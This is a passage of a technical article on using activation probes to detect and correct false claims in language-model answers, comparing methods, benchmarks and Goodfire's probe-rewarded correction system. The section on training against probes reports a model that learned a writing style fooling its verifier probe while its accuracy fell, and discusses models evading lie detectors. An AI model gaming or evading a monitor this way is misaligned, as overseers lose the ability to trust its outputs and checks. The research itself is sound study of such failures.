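The first turns the activations of all the claim's tokens into a single list for each layer:

**h**(l) = Σᵢ α(l, i) **h**(l, i), with α(l, i) = exp(**θ**·**h**(l, i)) / Σₖ exp(**θ**·**h**(l, k))

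Here **h**(l, i) is the list for token i at layer l, and **θ** is a learned vector that determines which tokens count most. If three tokens had **θ**·**h** values of 0, 1 and 2, their weights α would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The method can therefore put most of the weight on a name or a date if the useful information is there.

The second equation is an ordinary linear probe at each layer:

p(l) = σ(**w**·**h**(l))

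The third combines the layers:

INTRA = Σ β(l) q(p(l)) + b, summed over the middle third of the layers

The function q puts the layers on a common scale by replacing each probability with a value based on its rank among that layer's probabilities. Suppose layer 11 gave almost every claim a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, while layer 20's probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Without q, a probability of 0.45 from layer 11 would look undecided, although it is about as low as that layer's probabilities get. Regression then finds the weights β(l), using training claims that were not used to fit the first two equations.

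Vazhentsev and colleagues give the reader model the instruction "Generate true statement" and put the claim where the model's reply would go. A question placed before a statement can rotate the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so a probe trained with this framing shouldn't be used without it.

### Nine datasets

INTRA and the other trained methods learned from claims based on PopQA, a set of short questions about famous and obscure subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues then compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights to read the claims. The datasets include other PopQA claims, template sentences about cities and companies, claims by politicians and others that fact-checkers had examined, claims in 25 languages, and two sets of claims taken from long answers. In one of the long-answer sets, more than half of the claims failed a filter for whether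 they could stand alone, which again suggests that this kind of check depends heavily on how claims are extracted.

Some methods compute the probability the reader assigns to the claim's wording, some prompt the reader for a verdict, and the rest train a classifier on activations or attention. The table shows average AUROC for five of these methods and, for comparison, GPT-4.1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
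|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the reader, with five search snippets | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Asking the reader, no search | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Difference-of-averages probe | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, no search | – | – | – | 0.840 |

INTRA's lead of 0.013 over asking the model directly comes from PopQA, whose training split INTRA learned from. On the other eight datasets, INTRA averages about 0.717 and asking averages about 0.726. So on kinds of claims INTRA wasn't trained on, reading these models' activations worked no better than asking them.

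Asking may even be at a disadvantage here. The prompt calls for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the score is only that verdict, all the claims the reader labels true are tied, and AUROC gives only half credit for ties. Using the difference between the reader's scores for the two words might help, as it did with activation oracles.

INTRA takes 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking a model and 950 for asking a model with search. It also gives a score for every claim, whereas the models refused to judge, or gave a similar non-answer, for up to 58% of claims in languages other than English.

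Combining layers raised INTRA's average score with Llama from 0.744 using only layer 16 to 0.779 using layers 13 to 19. Using all the layers gave 0.763 because the first and last ones perform poorly. Layers 0 to 8 alone reached 0.653, and layers 24 to 32 reached 0.680. The best single layer differed between datasets, which would be expected if the model works out different kinds of facts at different depths.

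### Why template sentences are too easy

Average scores hide large differences between datasets. These are the results with Llama as the reader:

| Method | City templates | Claims from a Mistral model's long answers | Claims from Llama's long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-averages probe | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.563 |
| INTRA | 0.990 | 0.664 | 0.735 |
| Asking the reader | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.738 |
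| Probability of the claim's wording | 0.958 | 0.699 | 0.700 |
| Asking GPT-4.1 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 0.818 |

The difference-of-averages probe is nearly perfect on template sentences like "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" but not much better than guessing on claims from long answers. Its training data included no city sentences, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have used template datasets so often that they have designed their methods around them.

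How the false sentences are produced probably matters too. Researchers make a false city sentence by pairing a city with the wrong country, which usually gives a sentence that no competent model would write. The false claims in a long answer are ones that a model assigned enough probability to generate. A probe that separates Zürich in Switzerland from Zürich in Peru may therefore be unable to detect that a biography puts a linguist in the wrong academy.

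The same recipe can also fail on a different model. On the city sentences, the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.999 with Llama and 0.995 with Phi-4-mini, but 0.580 with Ministral. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe scored 0.840 on Google's Gemma 3 27B but 0.625 on its 2026 successor, Gemma 4 31B, in a test where the models play characters. The paper's own probe scored 0.945 and 0.964 on the same two models, so the newer model's activations still held information that the standard probe missed. Anyone who moves a check to a new model therefore has to test the probe again, even if the recipe worked well on earlier models.

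### Small readers, large writers

Han and colleagues also had smaller Llama models read the claims of larger ones. The table gives the AUROC for each pairing.

| Reader | 3B's claims | 8B's claims | 70B's claims | 405B's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Llama 8B | – | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| Llama 70B | – | – | 0.745 | 0.773 |
| Llama 405B | – | – | – | 0.758 |

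The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter readers scored the largest model's claims at least as well as that model did itself. Their lead was too small to mean much given the margins of error, but using the largest model's own activations clearly gave no large benefit.

Larger readers helped less consistently when the writer came from another company. On claims by GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC rose from 0.625 with the 3-billion-weight reader to 0.708 with the largest, but on biographies by ChatGPT, the 8-billion-weight reader beat the 70-billion-weight one (0.698 compared with 0.650). All the readers did worst on PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, so its claims can rest on documents that no reader has in its weights.

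In the benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B wrote two of the nine datasets. If a model had special access to its own claims, Llama's lead over the other readers should be largest on those two. With INTRA, Llama beat Ministral by 0.028 and 0.042 on its own sets, and by 0.059 and 0.063 on two sets written by other models. Llama seems to be the better reader in general, with no extra advantage on its own text. Ministral had the lowest score of the three readers on claims written by an older model from its own developer, Mistral.

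Companies don't give users the activations of models such as GPT-4, so in 2026 several groups deliberately began to use outside readers, which are separate models whose activations are measured as they read the answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. Each reader's best AUROC fell between 0.814 and 0.837, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than an 8-billion-parameter one.

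*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) used the same collection. A reader model processes the documents, question and answer in one pass, and a linear probe is applied to the average of the answer's activations at a middle layer. The AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four reader models. A single probe worked for all six models that wrote the answers, and leaving one of them out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

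Both studies test whether an answer agrees with a document the reader can see. Any careful reader can judge that, so, unsurprisingly, it hardly matters who wrote the answer. In one of the classifiers in Singh and colleagues' system, how the reader's attention moves over the source document accounts for more than 88% of the feature importance. If a claim about Vovin comes without a document, such a system has nothing to compare it with.

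Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same readers directly whether an answer contained unsupported material. For every reader, asking scored at least 0.166 lower in AUROC than the probe, and one reader scored 0.418, which is below chance. This gap is much larger than the one between asking and INTRA, which nearly tied, but the probe was trained on 15,090 labeled answers from the same collection, while the question was a single untuned prompt. A better prompt might close part of the gap.

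Their data also suggest that claims get harder to check as the models writing them improve. With the largest reader, the AUROC was 0.916 on answers from a Llama 2 model, which made unsupported statements in 46% of them, and 0.811 on answers from GPT-4, which did so in 9%. All six writers date from 2023, and today's models probably make even rarer and subtler mistakes.

A second October study, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), looked for the exact token where a false stretch begins. The models that read the text included Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from 2026. The study measured success by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. When Gemma 4 E2B read text written by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, the best F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.35 when SmolLM2 read its own text.

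Gemma is the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also tried the reverse, with SmolLM2 reading a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. On a measure where chance is 0.005, SmolLM2 scored 0.242 and Mistral, reading itself, scored 0.221. The comparison used one training run and 57 starting points, and Mistral did better with two of the five classifiers. The result makes a large advantage for self-reading unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

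### Plausible to a reader, or believed by the writer

These results support an objection to the whole approach. The labels that train the probe record whether documents support a claim, not what the writer model believed. An outside reader model given only the text of the claim predicts these labels about as well as the writer does. The score must therefore mostly reflect how plausible the claim is, which any model with broad knowledge can judge. Calling the score the writer's belief goes beyond what the experiment tested.

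The probability of a claim's wording is a crude measure of plausibility, but its average AUROC of 0.688 is only 0.045 below INTRA's, and it beats INTRA on the Mistral model's long answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found something similar in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first combined all the signs of likely error in a model's output into one strong detector, then added the hidden states. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Activations can therefore look very informative on their own and still add little to a detector that already uses the output.

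Plausibility here depends on the reading model's knowledge of the subject as well as on how likely the wording is. On PopQA, the probability of the wording failed to separate true claims from false ones for the most obscure subjects, but INTRA still separated them.

The usual reply to the objection is that models share knowledge. Han and colleagues suggest that models form similar internal representations of facts because they train on overlapping data. If two models have learned the same things from the same encyclopedias and websites, whether one represents a claim as true is good evidence of whether the other does. We would then expect outside readers to succeed even if every model has beliefs of its own.

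In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this reply. They trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's activations and others read a different model's. On the full test sets, the probes on a different model generally did about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected only whether the second model would answer correctly could still predict the first model's result about 80% of the time.

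Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on the model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling stored facts.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret. On these questions the outside model is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so any information its activations carry about its own success is misleading about the other model's. This handicaps the outside probe and exaggerates the gap. The gap is still evidence that activations carry information about the particular model they come from, because the handicap wouldn't exist otherwise. The experiment also used questions that a model was about to answer,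 and a model might represent less about itself when it reads a finished claim.

Han and colleagues have some evidence that the signal affects what the model writes. While the 8-billion-weight Llama wrote ten biographies, they held the five activations that counted most in a probe for that model near the far end of the range they take on supported claims. For example, they set one that averages 0.32 on supported claims to 0.73. The share of supported facts rose from 60% to 66%. Ten biographies is a small sample, but there is no obvious reason why changing a pattern that only reflected a reader's impression of the text would change what the model writes.

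Both sides are probably right about different claims. For widely known facts, an outside reader's verdict is good evidence of what the writer has stored, because nearly every model has stored the same thing. For an obscure linguist's academy memberships, one model may have learned the right academy, another the wrong one, and a third nothing. If an outside reader gave the Vovin claim a score of 0.05, that would be a reason to look it up, but not to think that the writer had internally represented it as doubtful.

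For finding errors, it hardly matters whether the model used to score the claims is the one that wrote them. The best scorer is the most accurate one, even if that means prompting a large model such as GPT-4.1 instead of reading a small model's internal representations. The choice matters a great deal for showing that a model wrote something it represented as false, because a more accurate scorer would reject some claims that the writer represented as true, making honest mistakes look like lies.

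A more direct test would train probes to predict the writer's own answers about each claim instead of whether the claim is true. Researchers could collect those answers by asking the writer about each claim several times in neutral terms, as Ren and colleagues do. They could then compare probes on the writer's activations with probes on an outside reader's, using only the claims on which the two models give different answers. If the outside reader's activations predicted the writer's answers just as well, there would be little reason to think that the probe detects anything specific to the writer.

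Using the same model to write the answer and process the claim about Vovin wouldn't settle the matter, because in Han and colleagues' pipeline the model processes the claim only after the answer is written, out of context and in GPT-4o-mini's wording.

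## Flagging and correcting claims while the answer is being written

Reading the writer model's activations as it produces the answer avoids relying on the extractor's wording, but makes whole claims awkward to score. A claim isn't complete until its sentence ends, and rewriting it to stand alone breaks its link to the tokens the model wrote. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead score names, dates, figures and citations, which they call entities. Each entity is a definite run of tokens, and a false claim usually contains one that is invented or out of place. Their probe scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation and no second model.

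### Labels from a model with web search

To train the probe, Obeso and colleagues collected more than 20,000 prompts about specialized topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. They asked models for as many specific details as possible, which produces many mistakes.

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labeled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. An entity had to be correct in its sentence as well as real, so a real academy should count as wrong if the answer says it elected Vovin and it never did. Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. A true but obscure detail that Claude couldn't confirm therefore counts as a hallucination, which may teach a probe to treat obscure details as false.

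The labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator who looked up 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a larger test, a model planted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the entities it checked in the unchanged text. It never labeled a planted error as supported, and the errors it missed were all ones it hadn't picked out to check.

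If 20 of the 100 entities in an answer were wrong, Claude would, at those rates, flag about 16 of them and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so more than two in five of its "hallucination" labels would be mistakes. The test would count a probe as wrong for scoring those 13 entities as true, and would give it credit for sharing Claude's tendency to flag obscure facts. When Claude Opus 4 relabeled some of the test answers, the AUROC changed by only about 0.01, but two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes.

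### One high-scoring token is enough

The basic detector is a linear probe on a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in the 8-billion-weight Llama. Unlike the truth probes described so far, it gives a high score to text that is probably false.

Labels apply to whole entities, but an error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore train the probe on a mixture of two penalties:

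(1 − ω) Σ cᵢ L(y, pᵢ) + ω Σ L(y, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over entities. L is the usual penalty, −ln p for a hallucinated entity and −ln(1 − p) for a supported one. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for other tokens, because most tokens are outside entities.

Suppose the birth year is wrong and the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token penalty is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, even though the probe's one high score is on the error. The second penalty uses only the highest score, so it is 0.11. If the birth year were right, the second penalty for the same scores would be 2.30, because one high score is enough to flag a correct entity. Training starts with ω at 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and gradually raises it to 1.

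A stronger version of the detector also trains adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model's layers. Adapters can change what the model writes, but penalizing changes to its next-token probabilities kept the 8-billion-weight Llama's behavior almost the same and lowered the detector's AUROC by less than 0.01.

### Results on long answers

These results are for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The recall column uses the cut-off at which the detector wrongly flags 10% of supported entities.

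| Method | Long factual answers, AUROC | Long factual answers, recall | Medical answers, AUROC | Trivia answers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 30% | 0.645 | 0.812 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 | 0.983 |

The probes did as well on medical answers, which weren't in their training data, as on the other long answers. The linear probe also scored 0.864 at telling correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones. These solutions contain hardly any names or dates, so the probe seems to detect errors more generally, not only invented entities.

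The linear probe for the 8-billion-weight Llama had an AUROC of 0.854 on prompts from LongFact, compared with the 0.80 that Han and colleagues reported for claims scored afterwards. The two experiments differ in their labels, what they score and how much training data they use, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that probing during writing works better.

A more flexible classifier may not help much. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels for a Qwen model. It raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95, but raised recall at a 10% false positive rate only from 69% to 70%. The AUROC figures may be wrong, since the paper reports identical numbers for accuracy.

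Asking the model worked much worse in the tests by Obeso and colleagues than in those by Vazhentsev and colleagues, where it nearly tied with reading activations. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's own answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, and training the models on this question barely helped. Perhaps a model tends to judge a sentence correct when it has just written it, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues presented each claim by itself.

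### Why practice on short answers is not enough

Trivia answers take much less work to label than long ones, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Training on more trivia didn't close the gap. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia.

Obeso and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the probes were otherwise identical. Their trivia set contains only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, and each answer has one entity to score. A probe can do well on such data by separating subjects the model answers accurately from subjects it doesn't. In a long answer, the model may get a person's field and employer right but the year of a prize wrong, and the probe has to find the one wrong detail among dozens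 of correct ones.

The simpler methods show a similar pattern. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.938 on trivia, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.918, but only 0.742 on long answers. Being unsure of the next word in a trivia answer is much the same as being unsure of the fact, but in the middle of a biography, a model can be unsure of the next word just because many true things could come next.

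### Real names in a false relation

Some statements are false even though every entity in them is correct. In "Paris lies south of Lyon", the error is the word "south", so a detector that checks only names, dates and citations would miss it.

Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, so its labels cover some of these cases. Half of the marked spans had five tokens or fewer, but one was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real and the year isn't wrong by itself, so the claim can be false only as a whole. Marking the phrase lets the probe learn from such errors, but a reader who sees a high score on it can't tell whether the academy, the year or the election is in doubt.

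Word order is a problem when scoring entities but not when checking finished claims, because a token's activations can't reflect later words. If a biography says "Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy", the probe can respond at the academy's name. If it says "The American Academy elected Vovin", nothing is wrong until the last word, so the flag would fall on a name that the model got right. Scoring entities avoids the extractor's mistakes but doesn't give the reader a complete statement to look up, which is the extractor's main benefit.

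### Stopping at a high score

A detector that runs while the model is writing can interrupt it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. If the detector scored any token above 0.5, the program stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know".

With the 70-billion-weight Llama, the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 100 questions, that comes to:

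| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe removed about five in six of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. The program gave up about 12 right answers to avoid 45 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. A medical service might accept that loss, but Obeso and colleagues consider it too large for users who expect answers.

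Abstaining also can't make up for missing knowledge. It raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on attempted questions from 5.5% to only 11.3%, so nearly nine in ten of its remaining answers were still wrong.

### Correcting the claim and carrying on

Stopping is even less practical for a long answer, because one false alarm would cut off the rest. The model can instead deal with the doubtful claim and continue. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and a version of Obeso and colleagues' prompts.

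1. A first probe divides the answer into checkable pieces. For each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to the same piece as the one before.
2. A second probe reads the activations across each piece and estimates the probability that it is false. The system acts when this reaches 0.7.
3. The program tells Gemma, in a separate prompt, that a student wrote the text and a grader has questioned the piece. Gemma chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short continuation.
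4. The program inserts a correction or retraction right after the doubtful piece, and the model continues its answer from there.

In one example, the answer credits Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles. The inserted text begins "actually, let me check that" and gives the right number, seven.

Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, labeled about five million pieces of Gemma's answers and found 23% of the pieces unsupported. When the original Gemma tried to correct those, it succeeded only 15% of the time. Prasad and colleagues therefore trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

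Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, score each attempt. They were trained to predict Gemini's grades. Training makes attempts that score above the average for their group more likely and those below it less likely. If four attempts at the same correction scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.4, so the first two would become more likely and the others less likely. The real system compares 32 attempts at a time. A retraction can score at most about 0.65 and a correction up to 0.95, because withdrawing a claim is easier than fixing it. An untrained copy of Gemma also checks each attempt, and unreadable or vague ones get no reward or a small penalty.

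### How much of the 58% needs the probes

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The table breaks this reduction down by cause, as a percentage of the original model's false claims. "Best of 32" means the model writes 32 replies to each flag, and the program selects the most common action, then the reply with the highest probe score.

| System | Fewer errors after training | Fewer later errors after insertions | Errors fixed or retracted | Total |
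|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with probes, insertions | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model with probes, no insertions | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model with probes, insertions | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| The same, best of 32 | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

Only the 10% in the first column remains if the model runs without the probes. The other 48 points, more than four fifths of the total, depend on them.

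The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8. With corrections inserted during writing, that fell to 9.6. The probes caught 5.4 of those, and the model correctly fixed or retracted 3.1. It also wrongly withdrew or "corrected" about 0.9 true claims, so the net gain was 2.2, leaving about 7.4. Retracted claims count as removed, although the reader still sees them, followed by the retraction.

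The largest effect is on what the model writes after an insertion. The original Gemma's replies were mostly bad, but inserting them still reduced errors by a quarter. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post suggests that a corrected mistake no longer leads to others and that the interruptions may push the model toward factual accuracy. The model made fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but the share that were false also fell, from 28% to 16%. Interrupting the model at random places would show how much of this effect depends on the probes being right.

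Training had the side effect of making Gemma more likely to abandon true claims that the probe wrongly flagged. About one flag in seven was wrong. Gemma stood by roughly 30% to 40% of these wrongly flagged claims before training and almost none afterwards. The reward scheme encourages this because it gives no reward for defending a claim.

In about 3% of answers, an insertion disrupted the rest of the answer. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model wrote partway through that it knew of no such case, then kept retracting what it wrote. Most standard test scores hardly changed, though one general-knowledge score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistakes it made could have been scored as improvements. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such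 problems.

### What the probes cost

Probes are attractive for training because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade every attempt during the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, based on 32,768 attempts per step and $35 per thousand web searches. Running the reward system on 128 rented processors for 12.4 hours cost $3,818, about a ninetieth as much.

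This comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes, which also needed Gemini's labels. Gemini checked the five million pieces twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, with one search per request, this would cost roughly $58,000. The saving for a single training run is therefore closer to a factor of five or six, and it grows if later runs reuse the probes.

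Asking Gemma to grade its own replies would also have taken little compute, but it worked poorly. The original model wrote 256 replies to each flag. Choosing among them with the probes raised the share of caught errors that were properly fixed or retracted from 17% to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 raised it only to 22%.

Goodfire offers some guesses about why a model would fail to use information in its activations. Models learn to write fiction, where inventing details is appropriate, and training may have rewarded confident answers that nobody checked. The parts of the model that evaluate a fact may also have little connection to the parts that produce the text.

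### Should a model train on a probe's score?

Some AI safety researchers object to using probes in training because training favors whatever raises the score. The model might become more accurate, or it might change so that the probe no longer detects its errors, which would also make the probe useless for checking the model later. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) addresses both outcomes. Its detector tracked truth but relied partly on spurious correlations.

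In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to recognize correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98. When they trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward, the average score rose to 0.99, but the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct work. Using the same probe only to choose among 16 attempts, without training the model on its score, raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

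In its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts part of the objection, agreeing that a model trained naively against a probe will learn to fool it. The company therefore runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the text that the trained model writes, so the trained model has to change what it writes to raise its score and can't do so just by changing its own activations.

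The results support this reply for the case Prasad and colleagues tested. Gemini's grades improved along with the probe scores, and the share of caught errors that the model handled properly rose from 17% to 52% without choosing among several replies. The reward probes had a success rate of about 55% on both the trained model's activations and the original's. Goodfire concludes that training could change the model's behavior far more easily than its representations.

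A frozen copy doesn't rule out the failure that Yeung and Ramaswamy saw, because their model raised its score through the text it wrote. Their probe also read a separate copy, although they updated that copy from the latest version of the model each round. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the arithmetic prevented the failure in their experiments. Goodfire had no such check for facts, but it limited the scores, penalized drift from a reference version of the model, and rejected vague or unreadable text. Any of these may have helped as much as the frozen copy.

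Goodfire's experiment also didn't test how well the probe that flags false claims works when a model is rewarded for getting claims past it. Training rewarded good corrections, never claims that passed the probe. When nothing was inserted, the probe caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, which suggests that this training had little side effect on how many false claims the probe catches.

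There is a wider dispute about whether to keep some tools for testing only. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, defends the research but says the strongest concern is that if developers use a probe in training and the warning signs disappear, they need another detector to tell whether the problem is gone or just hidden. The post replies that all training relies on imperfect measures, and that making one probe unreliable may leave other methods working. It describes regularly retraining the probe during training as more worrying than using a fixed one, because retraining puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. It also lists open questions, including whether researchers could simply train a new probe afterwards.

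Goodfire's essay proposes using one set of methods for training and another for testing. Developers can already test factual accuracy separately by checking claims against documents, as Gemini did here by searching the web. But this check can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and a developer who wants a probe to do so has good reason to keep the probe's score out of the reward.

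## When a truth signal counts as a belief

A probe can tell a lie from an honest mistake only if it reads what the model believes. A high AUROC doesn't show that the probe is reading beliefs, because a pattern in the activations can predict which claims are true without functioning as a belief in the model.

### Belief, knowledge and likely words

Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. If training had led a model to wrongly represent Vovin as a fellow of the American Academy, the model might have a belief about his memberships, but not knowledge of them. An encyclopedia, by contrast, contains knowledge but has no beliefs.

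Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in 2022 that a bare language model, like an encyclopedia, has no beliefs in the full sense, because it only predicts which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. They don't claim that it must help, since forming beliefs isn't useful in every situation, and they consider whether models have beliefs a mostly empirical question.

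Belief also differs from confidence in the next word. A model continuing a flat-earther's speech should give "flat" a high probability whatever it represents as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separates the two with a prompt that contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on simple facts in a chat format still ranked the true answers above the false ones, with an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest fell to 0.40. So at least some probes track more than how probable the wording is.

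Belief is harder to separate from a record of what people commonly say, because most of what people say on familiar subjects is true. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that one widely used set of scientific facts labels the statement that humans have five senses as true, though this popular view is not clearly correct. Labels like that give a probe a better score for tracking popular opinion. The danger is smaller for Vovin's memberships, because there is no popular opinion about them.

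### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that a claim and its negation get opposite verdicts and a paraphrase gets the same one.
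- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The standards apply to internal states because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over to language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is likelier by letting them choose one and paying them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

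### Accuracy on settled facts

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model ought to be right. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with topics such as whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. A probe that scores only 0.75 on biographical claims has not failed this standard, because the model may lack the information.

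On settled facts, truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list several that would fit the usual training data equally well, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and contains no negation".

They tested the last of these on a 33-billion-weight Llama model from 2023, using the kind of neural-network probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. On plain scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then added the plain versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data and trained new probes. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

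Researchers can add negations to the training data, but they can only remove a property that a probe confuses with truth if they have thought of it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found one that earlier work had missed, whether an answer obeys instructions. In its test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the older probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. Chat models learn to be honest and to follow instructions in the same training, which may be why a probe confuses the two.

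A probe can also be accurate on correctly labelled claims without detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes. A probe trained to predict truth could similarly reverse a model's systematic mistakes.

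Detecting errors and detecting beliefs therefore require different training data. Han and colleagues trained on difficult claims from real answers, which suits error detection. A probe meant to detect beliefs should instead be trained on facts the model surely has right, so that labeling a claim as true or false also labels what the model believes. But probes trained on simpler material tend to do worse on claims from long answers.

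### Coherence under "not", "and" and "or"

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negation comes from the model more than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. A probe passed a topic if its AUROC exceeded 0.5.

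| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 |
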